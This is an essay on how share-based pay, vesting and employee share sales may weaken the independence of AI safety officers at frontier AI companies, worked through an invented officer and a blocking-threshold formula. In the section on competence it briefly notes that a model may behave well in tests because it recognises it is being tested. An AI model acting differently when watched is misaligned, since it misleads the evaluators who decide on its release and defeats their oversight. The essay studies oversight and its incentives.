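# Equity, career dependence and the independence of AI safety officers

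## Safety officers at AI companies and what makes them independent

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to judge whether those models are safe enough to train, use or release. Their titles vary, but the term "safety officer" covers all of them here. Most are ordinary employees, so the company that wants to launch the model also pays them, largely in its own shares, and decides whether they keep their jobs. Auditors, bank risk managers and some aircraft engineers work under similar arrangements, and researchers have studied how those arrangements affect people's judgement.

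A few days before a model's planned launch, a safety officer usually has to decide whether its test results are good enough. The results cover how often the model helped a tester posing as an attacker, how often the safeguards failed, and which tests the team had no time to run. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced a similar question over its model Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier thought only that Astra might reach that level, and it ran more evaluations before deciding. The finding committed the company to stronger safeguards, which meant more work than if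 Astra had fallen just short. So people on a company's payroll do sometimes reach a conclusion that makes more work for the company, though how doing so affects them personally is a separate matter.

### Who makes the judgement

Saachi Jain is OpenAI's head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying in August that the research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to her. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jain took the post on an interim basis in July, when Johannes Heidecke left after two years and OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety. The Safety and Security Committee ranks above the staff and is made up of board members of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.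 According to the Foundation, the computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and its newest member is Paul Christiano, who came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. The policy does not name the officer.

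Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divides the work among committees. A forum called Launch Review approves model releases, according to Google (2026). A Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice-president for responsibility. The co-founder Shane Legg, who is the company's chief scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most tasks), leads an AGI Safety Council. Google DeepMind (2025) described that council's job as analysing risks and recommending safety measures.

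### Authority, competence and independence

A safety officer is independent if they can give an unwelcome safety judgement without losing money, position or future work for it. Independence is easy to confuse with authority, which is the power to stop a launch, and with competence, which is the ability to tell whether to stop one.

Authority is the easiest of these to find in company documents. Fortune (2025) reported in November of that year that Kolter's committee, which then had four members, could halt a release it found unsafe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has similar authority, since the power to approve would mean little without the power to refuse. This authority is harder to find at Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed much of the framework that Google published in April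 2026. But it called the governance section thin because Google had not explained who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

A competent safety officer understands the models and, above all, how tests can mislead. A model may behave well during a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. An officer who does not consider this will approve the model in good faith, and independence will not prevent the mistake.

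A person can have any one of these without the others. A tenured professor can call a model dangerous without losing income, but has no power to block its release. An officer with a veto can use it and then be passed over for promotion. Authority may even make dependence worse, because colleagues can more easily blame a delayed launch on one named person who refused to sign than on forty people who commented on a draft.

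Anthropic draws the same distinctions when it chooses outside reviewers. Its policy provides for external experts to review some of its risk assessments. They must have experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They must also have reasons to be candid, so a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic "and similar companies" is a poor choice. Finally, they may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family or romantic ties to its people, and the same rule applies to everyone above them in their own organisation's reporting chain. OpenAI has taken a similar approach with the four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, that it allowed to assess its systems from the inside in November 2026. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are usually waits before someone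 moves between an overseer and the organisation under review.

The governance section of Anthropic's policy has no such condition for the Responsible Scaling Officer. A financial tie that would disqualify an outside reviewer is therefore normal for the insider who approves the deployment. A fair defence is that insiders see the model every day and hear colleagues' concerns, and that Anthropic does not rely on one officer alone. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect a majority of the board. But the trustees are not close to the test results, and they depend on what the people who are closer are willing to report.

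Independence would not solve every problem safety officers face. David Robinson, whom Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes as a former leader of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports behind 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's complaint was about pace and culture, and an officer with no shares and a permanent job would have faced the same launch schedule.

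### How pay in shares works

OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, offering $555,000 a year plus equity, Fortune (2025) reported. Equity is an ownership stake given as pay. It can be shares, options (the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now) or units that turn into shares. The following example shows how equity works for one person, Petra. She, her company and all the figures in the example are invented.

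Petra joins an AI company as a safety officer on a salary of $400,000 and a grant of 40,000 shares. The company is private, so nobody can buy or sell its shares on a stock exchange. The most recent investors paid $100 a share, which gives the company, with its billion shares, a valuation of $100 billion. At that price Petra's grant is worth $4 million, ten times her salary.

She does not own any of the promised equity yet. The shares vest, or become hers, over four years, which is a common arrangement. If she leaves in the first year, she gets nothing. At the end of that year a quarter of the shares vest, and the rest follow steadily over the next three years.

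After two years, Petra owns 20,000 shares and is waiting for the other 20,000 to vest. The company's models have sold well, and new investors now pay $250 a share, which values the company at a little over $250 billion. Her vested and unvested shares are each worth $5 million, and she forfeits the unvested ones if she resigns or the company dismisses her. Her salary over the remaining two years totals $800,000.

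Petra has not yet received any cash from her shares. Her company is private, so she cannot sell them on a stock exchange, and like many private companies it does not let employees sell to anyone they choose. Instead, it holds a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders may sell some of their shares at a set price. The company decides when to hold it, who may take part and how much each person may sell. This time the limit is a fifth of vested shares. Petra sells 4,000 and receives $1 million before tax.

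At the end of her third year, the company lists on a stock exchange. Trading opens at $300, making Petra's 26,000 vested shares worth $7.8 million. She still cannot sell them because of a lock-up, a period after a listing (often about six months) when insiders may not sell. When it ends half a year later, the price has fallen to $240 and her shares are worth $6.24 million, a loss of more than $1.5 million. She will have noticed every piece of news that moved the price, including news about delayed models.

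Petra's reporting line runs from her manager, who sets her tasks and recommends her raise, to a head of safety, then another executive, and then the chief executive. Everyone on it also holds shares, and most hold more than she does.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's staff were in a position similar to Petra's in the later part of her story. When the company filed its registration statement on 26 October, its main class of shares had no public market, and it had applied to list them on the Nasdaq exchange. Google DeepMind's employees, by contrast, can sell vested shares without waiting for their employer to organise a sale, because shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, have traded publicly since long before the current AI boom.

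### Silence and bias

Suppose that in her second year, Petra tests the safeguards and they hold against 97 attacks out of 100, but nobody had agreed in advance what number would be enough. Her shares could change what she tells the company in two different ways.

She might think that 97 is too low but deliberately stay silent, because a delay would hurt the share price or annoy the people who decide whether she stays long enough to vest. Or she might sincerely come to believe that 97 is fine, because the three successful attackers were unusually skilled and a fix is on the way. If she would have judged the same numbers more harshly with no money at stake, she is unconsciously biased, and no test of honesty would reveal it because she is not lying.

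Many safety findings are matters of degree, which leaves plenty of room for bias. A central claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected, meaning harmful aims that show up across the board. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as only "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion can reasonably be stronger than any single piece of support, since separate lines of evidence can add up. But no formula determines how far they add up, and someone who wanted the answer to be "very unlikely" could get there by steps that each look reasonable. Readers can't tell from the wording whether anyone did so.

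A remedy for silence can fail to address bias. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, which helps an officer who is withholding a concern but not one who sincerely thinks the model is fine and so has nothing to report. Taking away Petra's shares would remove one reason for her to interpret the results favourably, but she would still fear dismissal. Agreeing on a pass mark before the tests begin should help somewhat with both bias and silence, because it leaves less to interpret and less to hide.

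Silence is also much easier to detect afterwards than bias, because it leaves drafts, messages to friends and sometimes a resignation essay. Bias leaves almost no evidence, and asking the officer doesn't help, because a biased officer would truthfully say that the results looked good enough. The public record of departures from AI companies is therefore a better guide to silence than to bias, and the best evidence on bias comes from experiments in other professions. Bias can also work against a launch. Many people take safety jobs because they already worry about AI, and some of them may interpret ambiguous results too pessimistically.

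### Five ties to the employer

Petra depends on the company in several ways, and the company could reduce one without changing the others. The size of her stake determines how much she loses if a blocked launch lowers the company's value. She depends on the company more if she can sell that stake only when the company allows it. Any exit agreement she signs may contain a nondisparagement clause, which forbids her to criticise the company even if what she says is true. The people she reports to control her pay, her budget and whether she is dismissed, and they may want the launch to go ahead.

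Finally, safety officers depend on the industry for their next job. Few companies build models at this level, and they hire from one another. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, according to VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness*. Competition for safety staff gives officers somewhere to go after a dispute with their employer. But these rivals are also the only places that offer the same work at the same pay, so a reputation for blocking launches could hurt an officer's chances at all of them.

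Robinson's essay called for AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. Naval Reactors, the US government office responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, avoids most of these ties. Private contractors design and build the reactors under its direction, but its own staff are on the government payroll. An engineer there who rejects a contractor's work is not paid in that contractor's shares and does not report to anyone at the contractor. The engineer may still hope to work for the contractor one day, and the office itself wants the Navy to have its ships, so government pay does not remove every incentive to approve the work.

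## How equity raises the cost of blocking a launch

After two years at the hypothetical company, Petra holds $10 million in shares, half of them vested. If she blocks a launch and the delay takes 3% off the company's value, she loses $300,000, or nine months' salary. If she approves it and the model causes a serious accident, her shares could fall much further, and she will have failed to prevent harm to others. A short calculation gives how likely she must think an accident is before she would block the launch, and that probability rises with the size of her stake.

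### The threshold for blocking

Let E be the value of the officer's equity. Blocking the launch delays it, which reduces the company's value by a fraction d and costs her Ed. If the launch goes ahead, an accident happens with probability q. The accident would reduce the company's value by a fraction L and cost her EL. She also cares about the people it would hurt, and would pay up to H dollars to prevent it even if she owned no shares. Her expected cost from launching is therefore q(EL + H).

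An officer who weighs only these costs blocks the launch when q(EL + H) is greater than Ed. Dividing both sides by EL + H gives the threshold:

q = Ed / (EL + H)

If she thinks an accident is less likely than this, she approves the launch. A higher threshold means that she accepts more risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 3%, L is 50% and H is $5 million. An officer with a $1 million stake loses $30,000 by blocking. An accident would cost her $500,000 in shares plus the $5 million of concern, or $5.5 million in all. Her threshold is therefore $30,000 divided by $5.5 million, or about 0.5%. For Petra, who has a $10 million stake, the threshold is $300,000 divided by $10 million, or 3%. For an officer with a $100 million stake, it is $3 million divided by $55 million, or about 5.5%.

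So if all three officers see the same test results, care equally about the harm and put the chance of an accident at 2%, the one with $1 million in shares blocks the launch and the other two approve it.

As E grows, the threshold rises towards a limit of d/L, because H becomes negligible next to EL and the E on the top and bottom of the fraction cancels. Here the limit is 6%, the level at which a shareholder with no concern for the victims would block. An officer's threshold is half this limit when her stake equals H/L, which is $10 million with these inputs, the size of Petra's stake.

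The limit is much higher if the harm falls mostly on outsiders. Suppose criminals use the model to attack hospitals, and the company's shares fall only 5%. Then d/L is 3% divided by 5%, or 60%. A shareholder who cared only about money would want to launch even if the attacks were more likely than not.

| Officer's stake | Threshold if an accident costs shareholders 50% | Threshold if it costs them 5% |
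|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| $10 million | 3% | 5.5% |
| $100 million | 5.5% | 30% |
| $1 billion | 5.9% | 55% |
| Limit (d/L) | 6% | 60% |

With a stake of $1 million, nearly all of the officer's caution comes from H, so the size of a fall in the share price makes almost no difference. If the stake is $1 billion, the officer is cautious almost entirely because the share price could fall, and harm that would not lower it barely affects their decision.

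The 60% threshold is far from a reasonable standard. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, a delay costs its shareholders 3% of that ($45 billion), and an accident costs them 5% ($75 billion). If the accident also costs the public $1 trillion, someone who counted everyone's losses equally would block the launch once the chance of an accident reached about 4% ($45 billion divided by $1,075 billion). As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has accepted a duty to think more like that person than like a shareholder. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. But the value of an officer's shares depends only on the stockholders' financial interests.

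### How solid the inputs are

The cost of a delay, d, is hard to estimate, but Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 offers a rough comparison. Its revenue grew 45%, to $16.8 billion, which disappointed some observers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used prediction markets to estimate that the company's value fell about 4% as a result. He thought it would have fallen further if traders had not already known that Anthropic's models had lost ground to its rivals'. A blocked launch could leave a company with a weaker product for a similar length of time, so 3% is at least a sensible order of magnitude for d.

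The figure for d could also be far too low. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A few lost months could then do lasting damage. If d were 10%, Petra's threshold would rise to 10% and the limit to 20%.

A rule that made every company wait would have the opposite effect, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. If d fell to 1%, Petra would block at 1%, and even an officer with an enormous stake would block at 2%. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A delay required of every company would cost anyone with a large stake much less than a voluntary one. That fits Mowshowitz's reading of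 the company's filing, which is that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants any slowing of AI development to apply across the industry.

The weakest assumption is that H stays at $5 million however rich the officer is. Most people would pay more to prevent a disaster if they had $100 million than if they had $1 million. If H is instead always half of the officer's stake, as it happens to be for Petra, then E cancels and everyone from the newest employee to the founder blocks at 3%.

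The temptation to approve a launch probably depends on what share of a person's wealth is in the company. If a delay lowers the share price by 3%, an officer with $1 million in savings and $1 million in shares loses 1.5% of her wealth. With the same savings and $10 million in shares, she loses 2.7%, and with $100 million, almost 3%. Most of the increase comes with the first few million dollars of shares. A billionaire founder may therefore be no more tempted than an employee with $20 million in shares and a mortgage, and cutting a stake from $100 million to $50 million might do very little to reduce the temptation.

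H also depends on the kind of accident. An officer who believes that a model could kill her family and millions of others might put H at $1 billion. With Petra's stake, she would block the launch once the probability of such an accident reached about 0.03%, and her shares would hardly affect that decision. Her shares matter more for fraud, cyberattacks and other serious harms that she can imagine the company surviving, or if she does not really believe in the catastrophe.

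The calculation also assumes the officer already knows q, but estimating q is most of her job. No formula turns Petra's test results into the probability of an accident. Suppose that with no money at stake she would estimate 4%, which is above her threshold. If she reads the same results a little more favorably and estimates 2%, she approves the launch and keeps her $300,000. The formula describes a deliberate trade-off, but the sums in it also show how strong the financial pull is on an officer who believes she isn't making one.

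An officer who blocks a launch may also be dismissed or passed over for promotion, even if they own no shares. The threshold formula leaves out this risk and covers only the effect of equity.

### What safety staff and founders own

Companies disclose more about safety staff's salaries than about their equity. OpenAI advertised a $555,000 salary for its head of preparedness, but outsiders cannot tell how much equity came with it. If the equity had been worth four years' salary, or about $2.2 million, the officer's threshold would have been about 1% with the illustrative inputs. The threshold would then have risen with the share price, without anyone deciding to raise it.

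Pledges to donate shares are a better guide to the size of employees' stakes at Anthropic. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the company's staff take part in a programme for donating shares, and that TechCrunch estimates they have pledged about $23 billion in stock. If 5,000 people had made those pledges, the average would be $4.6 million each, and if 2,500 had, it would be $9.2 million. Individual stakes vary widely, because early employees own far more than recent ones, but these sums cover only the shares that people plan to give away. A stake like Petra's would be unremarkable for someone who has worked there for several years. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the Associated Press likewise expected many employees to become millionaires as they sold their vested stock.

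Anthropic disclosed its seven co-founders' stakes before it listed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each holds between 232 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company. The $14 billion is based on the $58.90 a share that investors paid in the last private funding round. Anthropic (2026) then priced its public offering at $83 on 18 November. At that price 240 million shares are worth $19.9 billion, in line with the figure in CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, the same holding is worth about $21 billion. This slightly overstates the founders' wealth, since about 1% of each holding consists of options and units, and a founder has to pay to exercise the options.

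Some of the seven work directly on safety. Chris Olah leads Anthropic's interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and owns shares worth about $21.3 billion. Two others have served as Responsible Scaling Officer, first Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, whose appointment Anthropic announced in October 2024. Version 3.4 of the scaling policy, which took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026), does not name the officer. If Kaplan still holds the post, the person who signs off on Anthropic's models has a stake of about $21.2 billion.

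A delay that lowers the value of shares by 3% would cost a founder with $21 billion about $630 million. With H at $5 million, the founder's threshold is almost exactly 6%. It would fall to Petra's 3% only if H equalled EL, which is $10.5 billion. That is half the value of the founder's shares, just as Petra's H is half the value of hers, though it sounds like an absurd price for anyone's conscience. Whether a founder's judgement is worse than Petra's depends on whether people think about money more in absolute terms or relative to what they own.

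Founders also live with share price swings much larger than 3%. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, which took about $2 billion from each founder on paper. Someone who can tolerate that may not worry much about a 3% loss. But nobody at Anthropic chose that fall, whereas a founder who blocks a launch personally causes the loss, both for themselves and for every colleague with shares.

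Even a public listing leaves gaps in the ownership record. Benjamin Mann has been at Anthropic since it began and is often called a co-founder, but Lichtenberg notes that he is missing from the ownership table. Most of the people who run the safety tests are missing from it too.

### Can shares make an officer more careful?

There is a serious argument that safety officers should own shares, because they would then have the same reason to fear a disaster as the company's other owners. If the company collapses after an accident, a shareholder loses part of her wealth, while someone paid only in salary keeps what she has earned and can look for another job. The share price also reflects profits that investors expect many years from now, so owning shares should reward safety officers for keeping the company out of trouble for a long time.

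The formula partly supports this. Equity adds EL to the cost of an accident, and a larger L makes the officer stricter. If an accident would wipe out the company, L is 100% and Petra blocks at 2% instead of 3%. But the same shares add Ed to the cost of blocking. To tell which effect is larger, we have to include the launch's benefit to users, which the calculation has so far left out.

Without that benefit, an officer with no shares would block at any risk above zero, which no sensible person would do. So let B be the amount she would pay to spare users the delay. The threshold becomes:

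q = (Ed + B) / (EL + H)

With no shares, Petra's threshold is B/H. If B is $100,000 and H is $5 million, she blocks at 2%. As her stake grows, the threshold moves from 2% towards d/L. With the original inputs, d/L is 6%, so her shares make her more lenient, raising the threshold to 4%. If the delay is short and costs the company only 0.5% of its value, d/L is 1%, and she blocks at 1.5%, which is stricter than she would be without shares.

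Owning shares can encourage a safety officer to ask for another week of testing when a failure would devastate the company. But it discourages her from holding a model back for months, especially when other people would bear the damage. Those are the decisions where a company most needs someone independent.

The argument about long-term survival also depends on how long Petra keeps her shares. Suppose she expects to have sold half of them before an accident could happen. A delay would still lower the price she gets for all her shares, but an accident would cost her $2.5 million instead of $5 million. In the original formula, her threshold rises from 3% to 4%, and the limit doubles to 12%.

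A large enough accident would surely hurt an AI company's valuation, but it is less clear that investors punish a company for taking weaker precautions before anything has gone wrong. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, follows Anthropic's valuation as its safety ratings declined. SaferAI, which grades how AI developers manage risk, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its scaling policy's commitment to pause development under certain conditions. That month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and by November it was worth about $1.5 trillion.

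This does not prove that investors like weak precautions. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, which could easily have hidden a small penalty for the lower ratings. Investors may also have disagreed with SaferAI, or thought that a commitment to pause alone did little for safety. But the evidence does count against the idea that the share price gives an officer early encouragement to be careful. If the market reacts only to accidents, her reward for careful work is that her shares don't fall later, and no one can easily see a fall that never happened.

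Mowshowitz noticed something similar in how Anthropic presented itself to investors. He thought its filing played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic had expected investors to reward those sacrifices, it would have had every reason to advertise them. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he credits the company with sometimes doing things he greatly appreciates at substantial sacrifice to itself. Its leaders already held billions of dollars in shares by then, so a large stake clearly does not rule out such decisions, though nobody knows how many more they would have made without it.

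### What the founders' pledge changes

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price. If they honor it, a co-founder with $21 billion in shares will give away $16.8 billion and keep $4.2 billion, which looks like a large reduction in the personal reward for launching.

If H is $5 million, the pledge leaves the threshold at about 6%, even for a founder who places no value on the donated money. E would fall from $21 billion to $4.2 billion, but both figures are far larger than $5 million. The pledge makes a difference only if the founder's concern about harm is in the billions. If H is $5 billion, the threshold falls from 4.1% to 1.8%. That founder would be much more cautious, but would have to care intensely about the victims of an accident and not at all about the people the donations would help.

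Few donors are indifferent to the value of the shares they give away. Pollard recounts that Kaplan and Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a shared car ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Someone with that interest still wants the shares to be worth more, because a higher price pays for more vaccines or research. If a founder values a donated dollar as much as one kept, E is still the full $21 billion and the pledge doesn't change the threshold. If a donated dollar counts for half as much, the threshold with H at $5 billion is 3.3%.

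Giving might even strengthen the incentive. A person can do only so much with a second or third billion dollars, which is a good reason to think founders care less about each extra dollar than Petra does. Charity largely removes that limit, because a fund for fighting extreme poverty can use the ten-billionth dollar almost as well as the first. It also gives founders a more respectable reason to want the launch. People may be much less suspicious of their own judgement when the money would go to the poor than when it would make them richer.

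Anthropic has tied other charitable money to its share price. It put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes reports that the board may add 2% of the company for each 50% rise in value above a baseline. If the baseline is the offering price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition would come at about $124.50 a share and be worth more than $40 billion. The fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts were together worth about $144 billion at the 23 November price, excluding the founders' pledge. A 3% fall in the share price would reduce that total by more than $4 billion, several times what any one founder would lose.

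The founders can also withdraw the pledge at any time before they transfer the shares. In its filing, Anthropic calls their promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have yet to decide on amounts, dates and recipients. They would keep their influence even after giving the shares away, because the special share that carries 50.1% of the stockholder vote has no economic value and is separate from the pledged equity.

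Ordinary employees have a stronger version of the donor's incentive, because Anthropic adds to what they give. It adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each pledged by newer staff. If Petra were a longer-serving employee there and pledged half of her $10 million, she would keep $5 million, and charities would receive the other $5 million plus $15 million from the company, all in shares. If she cared about the charities' money as much as her own, $25 million that mattered to her would depend on the share price, instead of $10 million. A delay that lowered the share price by 3% would then cost her $750,000, and her threshold for blocking the launch would rise from 3% to 4.3%.

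## Vesting, tender offers and stock-market listings

Two safety officers at the same company can each have $10 million in shares but stand to lose very different amounts by blocking a launch. Suppose one joined five years ago, owns all her shares outright and can sell them through a broker today. The other joined eleven months ago, owns none of hers yet, and will be able to sell them only when the company arranges a sale. A 3% fall in the share price costs each of them $300,000. But if the company dismisses them both, the longer-serving officer keeps her shares and the newer one loses all of hers. The amounts differ because the company controls when shares become an employee's own and when the employee can sell them.

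### What dismissal adds to the cost of objecting

So far, the cost of blocking a launch has been Ed, the value of Petra's equity multiplied by the fall in the company's value. To include dismissal, let U be the value of her unvested shares and r the increase in her chance of losing her job if she objects. Her expected cost is then:

Ed + rU

Suppose Petra has not sold any shares about five months after her second anniversary. Her stake is worth $10 million, of which $4 million is unvested. If blocking the launch lowers the share price by 3% and raises her chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, her expected loss is $300,000 from the lower price plus $400,000 from the risk of losing her unvested shares, or $700,000 in all. With the inputs used earlier, she would now block the launch only if she put the chance of an accident above 7%, instead of 3%.

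The sum is about $12,000 too high, because if Petra is dismissed she no longer suffers the 3% fall on shares she has forfeited. The 10-point rise in her risk of dismissal matters far more, and it is a guess. The dismissal term would be $80,000 at 2 points and $1.2 million at 30 points. Petra's decision depends on the risk she believes she is running, so safety officers could be frightened even at a company that has never dismissed anyone for objecting.

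The table follows Petra through her four years, with the share price held at $250 so that only vesting changes.

| Time since joining | Unvested shares | Cost of a 3% fall | Expected loss from dismissal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day before the first anniversary | $10 million | $300,000 | $1 million | $1.3 million |
| One day after it | $7.5 million | $300,000 | $750,000 | $1.05 million |
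| Two years | $5 million | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Three years | $2.5 million | $300,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 |
| Four years | None | $300,000 | None | $300,000 |

Her stake is $10 million in every row, but she would lose more than four times as much by objecting just before her first anniversary as by objecting after four years. Many companies make further grants before the original one has fully vested, so an employee they want to keep may never reach the fully vested position in the last row.

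Resigning in protest costs an officer much more than objecting, because she is certain to lose her unvested shares instead of only risking them. If Petra resigned at two years, she would lose $5 million. She would normally keep her vested shares, although OpenAI once threatened those too in its exit papers.

### How a tender offer works

The terms of a tender offer determine how much cash an employee can get for her vested shares. For example, in OpenAI's December 2024 sale, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares from roughly 400 current and former employees (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*).

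The price was $210 a share, in line with the $157 billion valuation that investors had agreed with OpenAI in October. Employees had until 24 December to decide whether to sell at that price. Because the price was fixed, delaying a launch in the week before the deadline would not have changed what anyone received, unless the buyer pulled out.

To take part, a person needed stock units that OpenAI had issued more than two years earlier. A safety officer who had joined 18 months before the sale could not have sold any shares, even if some of hers had vested. Those who qualified could sell up to $10 million of stock each.

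OpenAI also gave current employees priority over former employees. Current employees could sell up to the full $10 million, while former employees were assured that they could sell at least $2 million. The priority mattered because the eligible shares were worth $2 billion, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. Suppose that 300 current employees had $4 million each to sell, 100 former employees had $8 million each, and everyone wanted to sell everything. The current employees would sell all their shares, for $1.2 billion. That would leave $400 million for the former employees, or $4 million each, half of what they wanted to sell. If all 400 had instead sold the same proportion of their shares (80%), each former employee would have sold $6.4 million.

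Someone who can't take part in a tender offer, or can sell only some of her shares, has few good options. She can wait for another or for a stock-market listing. She can look for a private buyer, but the company can usually refuse the transfer. She may find a lender who will accept the shares as security, though she would then owe money against shares whose price could collapse. In the meantime, most of her wealth stays in one company.

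The cost of exclusion depends on the value of the shares Petra hopes to sell and the discount she would accept to sell them now. Suppose she hopes to sell $1 million of shares, but would accept as little as $800,000 in cash rather than keep them for another year. Exclusion then costs her $200,000. If objecting to a launch raised her chance of exclusion by 10 percentage points, that would add $20,000 to the cost of objecting, far less than the $400,000 from possible dismissal. For someone hoping to sell $10 million of shares and willing to accept the same percentage discount, it would add $200,000.

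Even without any threat of exclusion, a cap on sales keeps officers' stakes large. Each share Petra sells reduces what she loses when a delay lowers the price. A company could reduce its safety officers' stakes by letting them sell more shares than their colleagues, or sell sooner.

### OpenAI's employee sales, 2024 to 2026

The ranking in December 2024 was milder than OpenAI's earlier rules. According to Goldman, previous sales had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. A penalty for joining competitors is especially restrictive for a safety officer, because most similar jobs are at competitors. An officer who fell out with OpenAI and moved to Anthropic could have found it harder to sell shares she had already earned.

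OpenAI changed this after public criticism. In June 2024, CNBC reported that the company had told employees that current and former staff could take part equally in its annual tender offers. The December rules fell short of that because current staff still came first, but the penalty for joining a competitor seems to be gone. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, would apparently qualify to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned.

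The sums then grew quickly. In October 2025, more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026. The usual figure for the valuation is $500 billion, though accounts differ. Together, those 75 people received about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the total, while the others sold an average of about $8 million each.

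An officer with $30 million in the bank can afford to lose her job. She may still own far more than that in shares and could lose a great deal if the price fell, but she no longer needs the company's next share sale to buy a house or pay for her children's education. An officer with the same total wealth in unsold shares doesn't have that kind of independence. If OpenAI kept something like its two-year rule of 2024, the newest staff wouldn't have it either, and they also have the most unvested equity to lose.

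In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. The price valued the company at $852 billion, roughly the same as its latest funding round. In earlier employee share sales, the buyers were Thrive Capital, SoftBank and other investors. A company needs an outside investor's agreement on the price and amount of a sale, but in a buyback it decides both itself. That gives it more control over its employees' access to money, though it can use that control generously, as the size of this buyback suggests.

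Anthropic used outside buyers for its 2026 employee share sale, which valued the company at about $350 billion. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, current and former employees could sell if they had at least a year's service. Anthropic's valuation had more than tripled by the time it listed in November, so employees who had been too new to sell had done better, on paper, than colleagues who sold. But nobody could have counted on that rise, and the sale had given their colleagues some financial independence from the company, which the newer employees were still waiting for.

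### Where the two listings stand

A stock-market listing eventually ends a company's control over who may sell its shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 18 November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). It now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It has lowered the valuation it is seeking from private investors, from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because they showed less interest than it had hoped. If OpenAI lists in June 2027 with a 180-day lock-up, its staff will not be able to sell freely until that December.

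About 5,300 Anthropic employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity after the company's listing, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). The average is almost $44 million each, but early employees pull it up, and many recent recruits must own far less.

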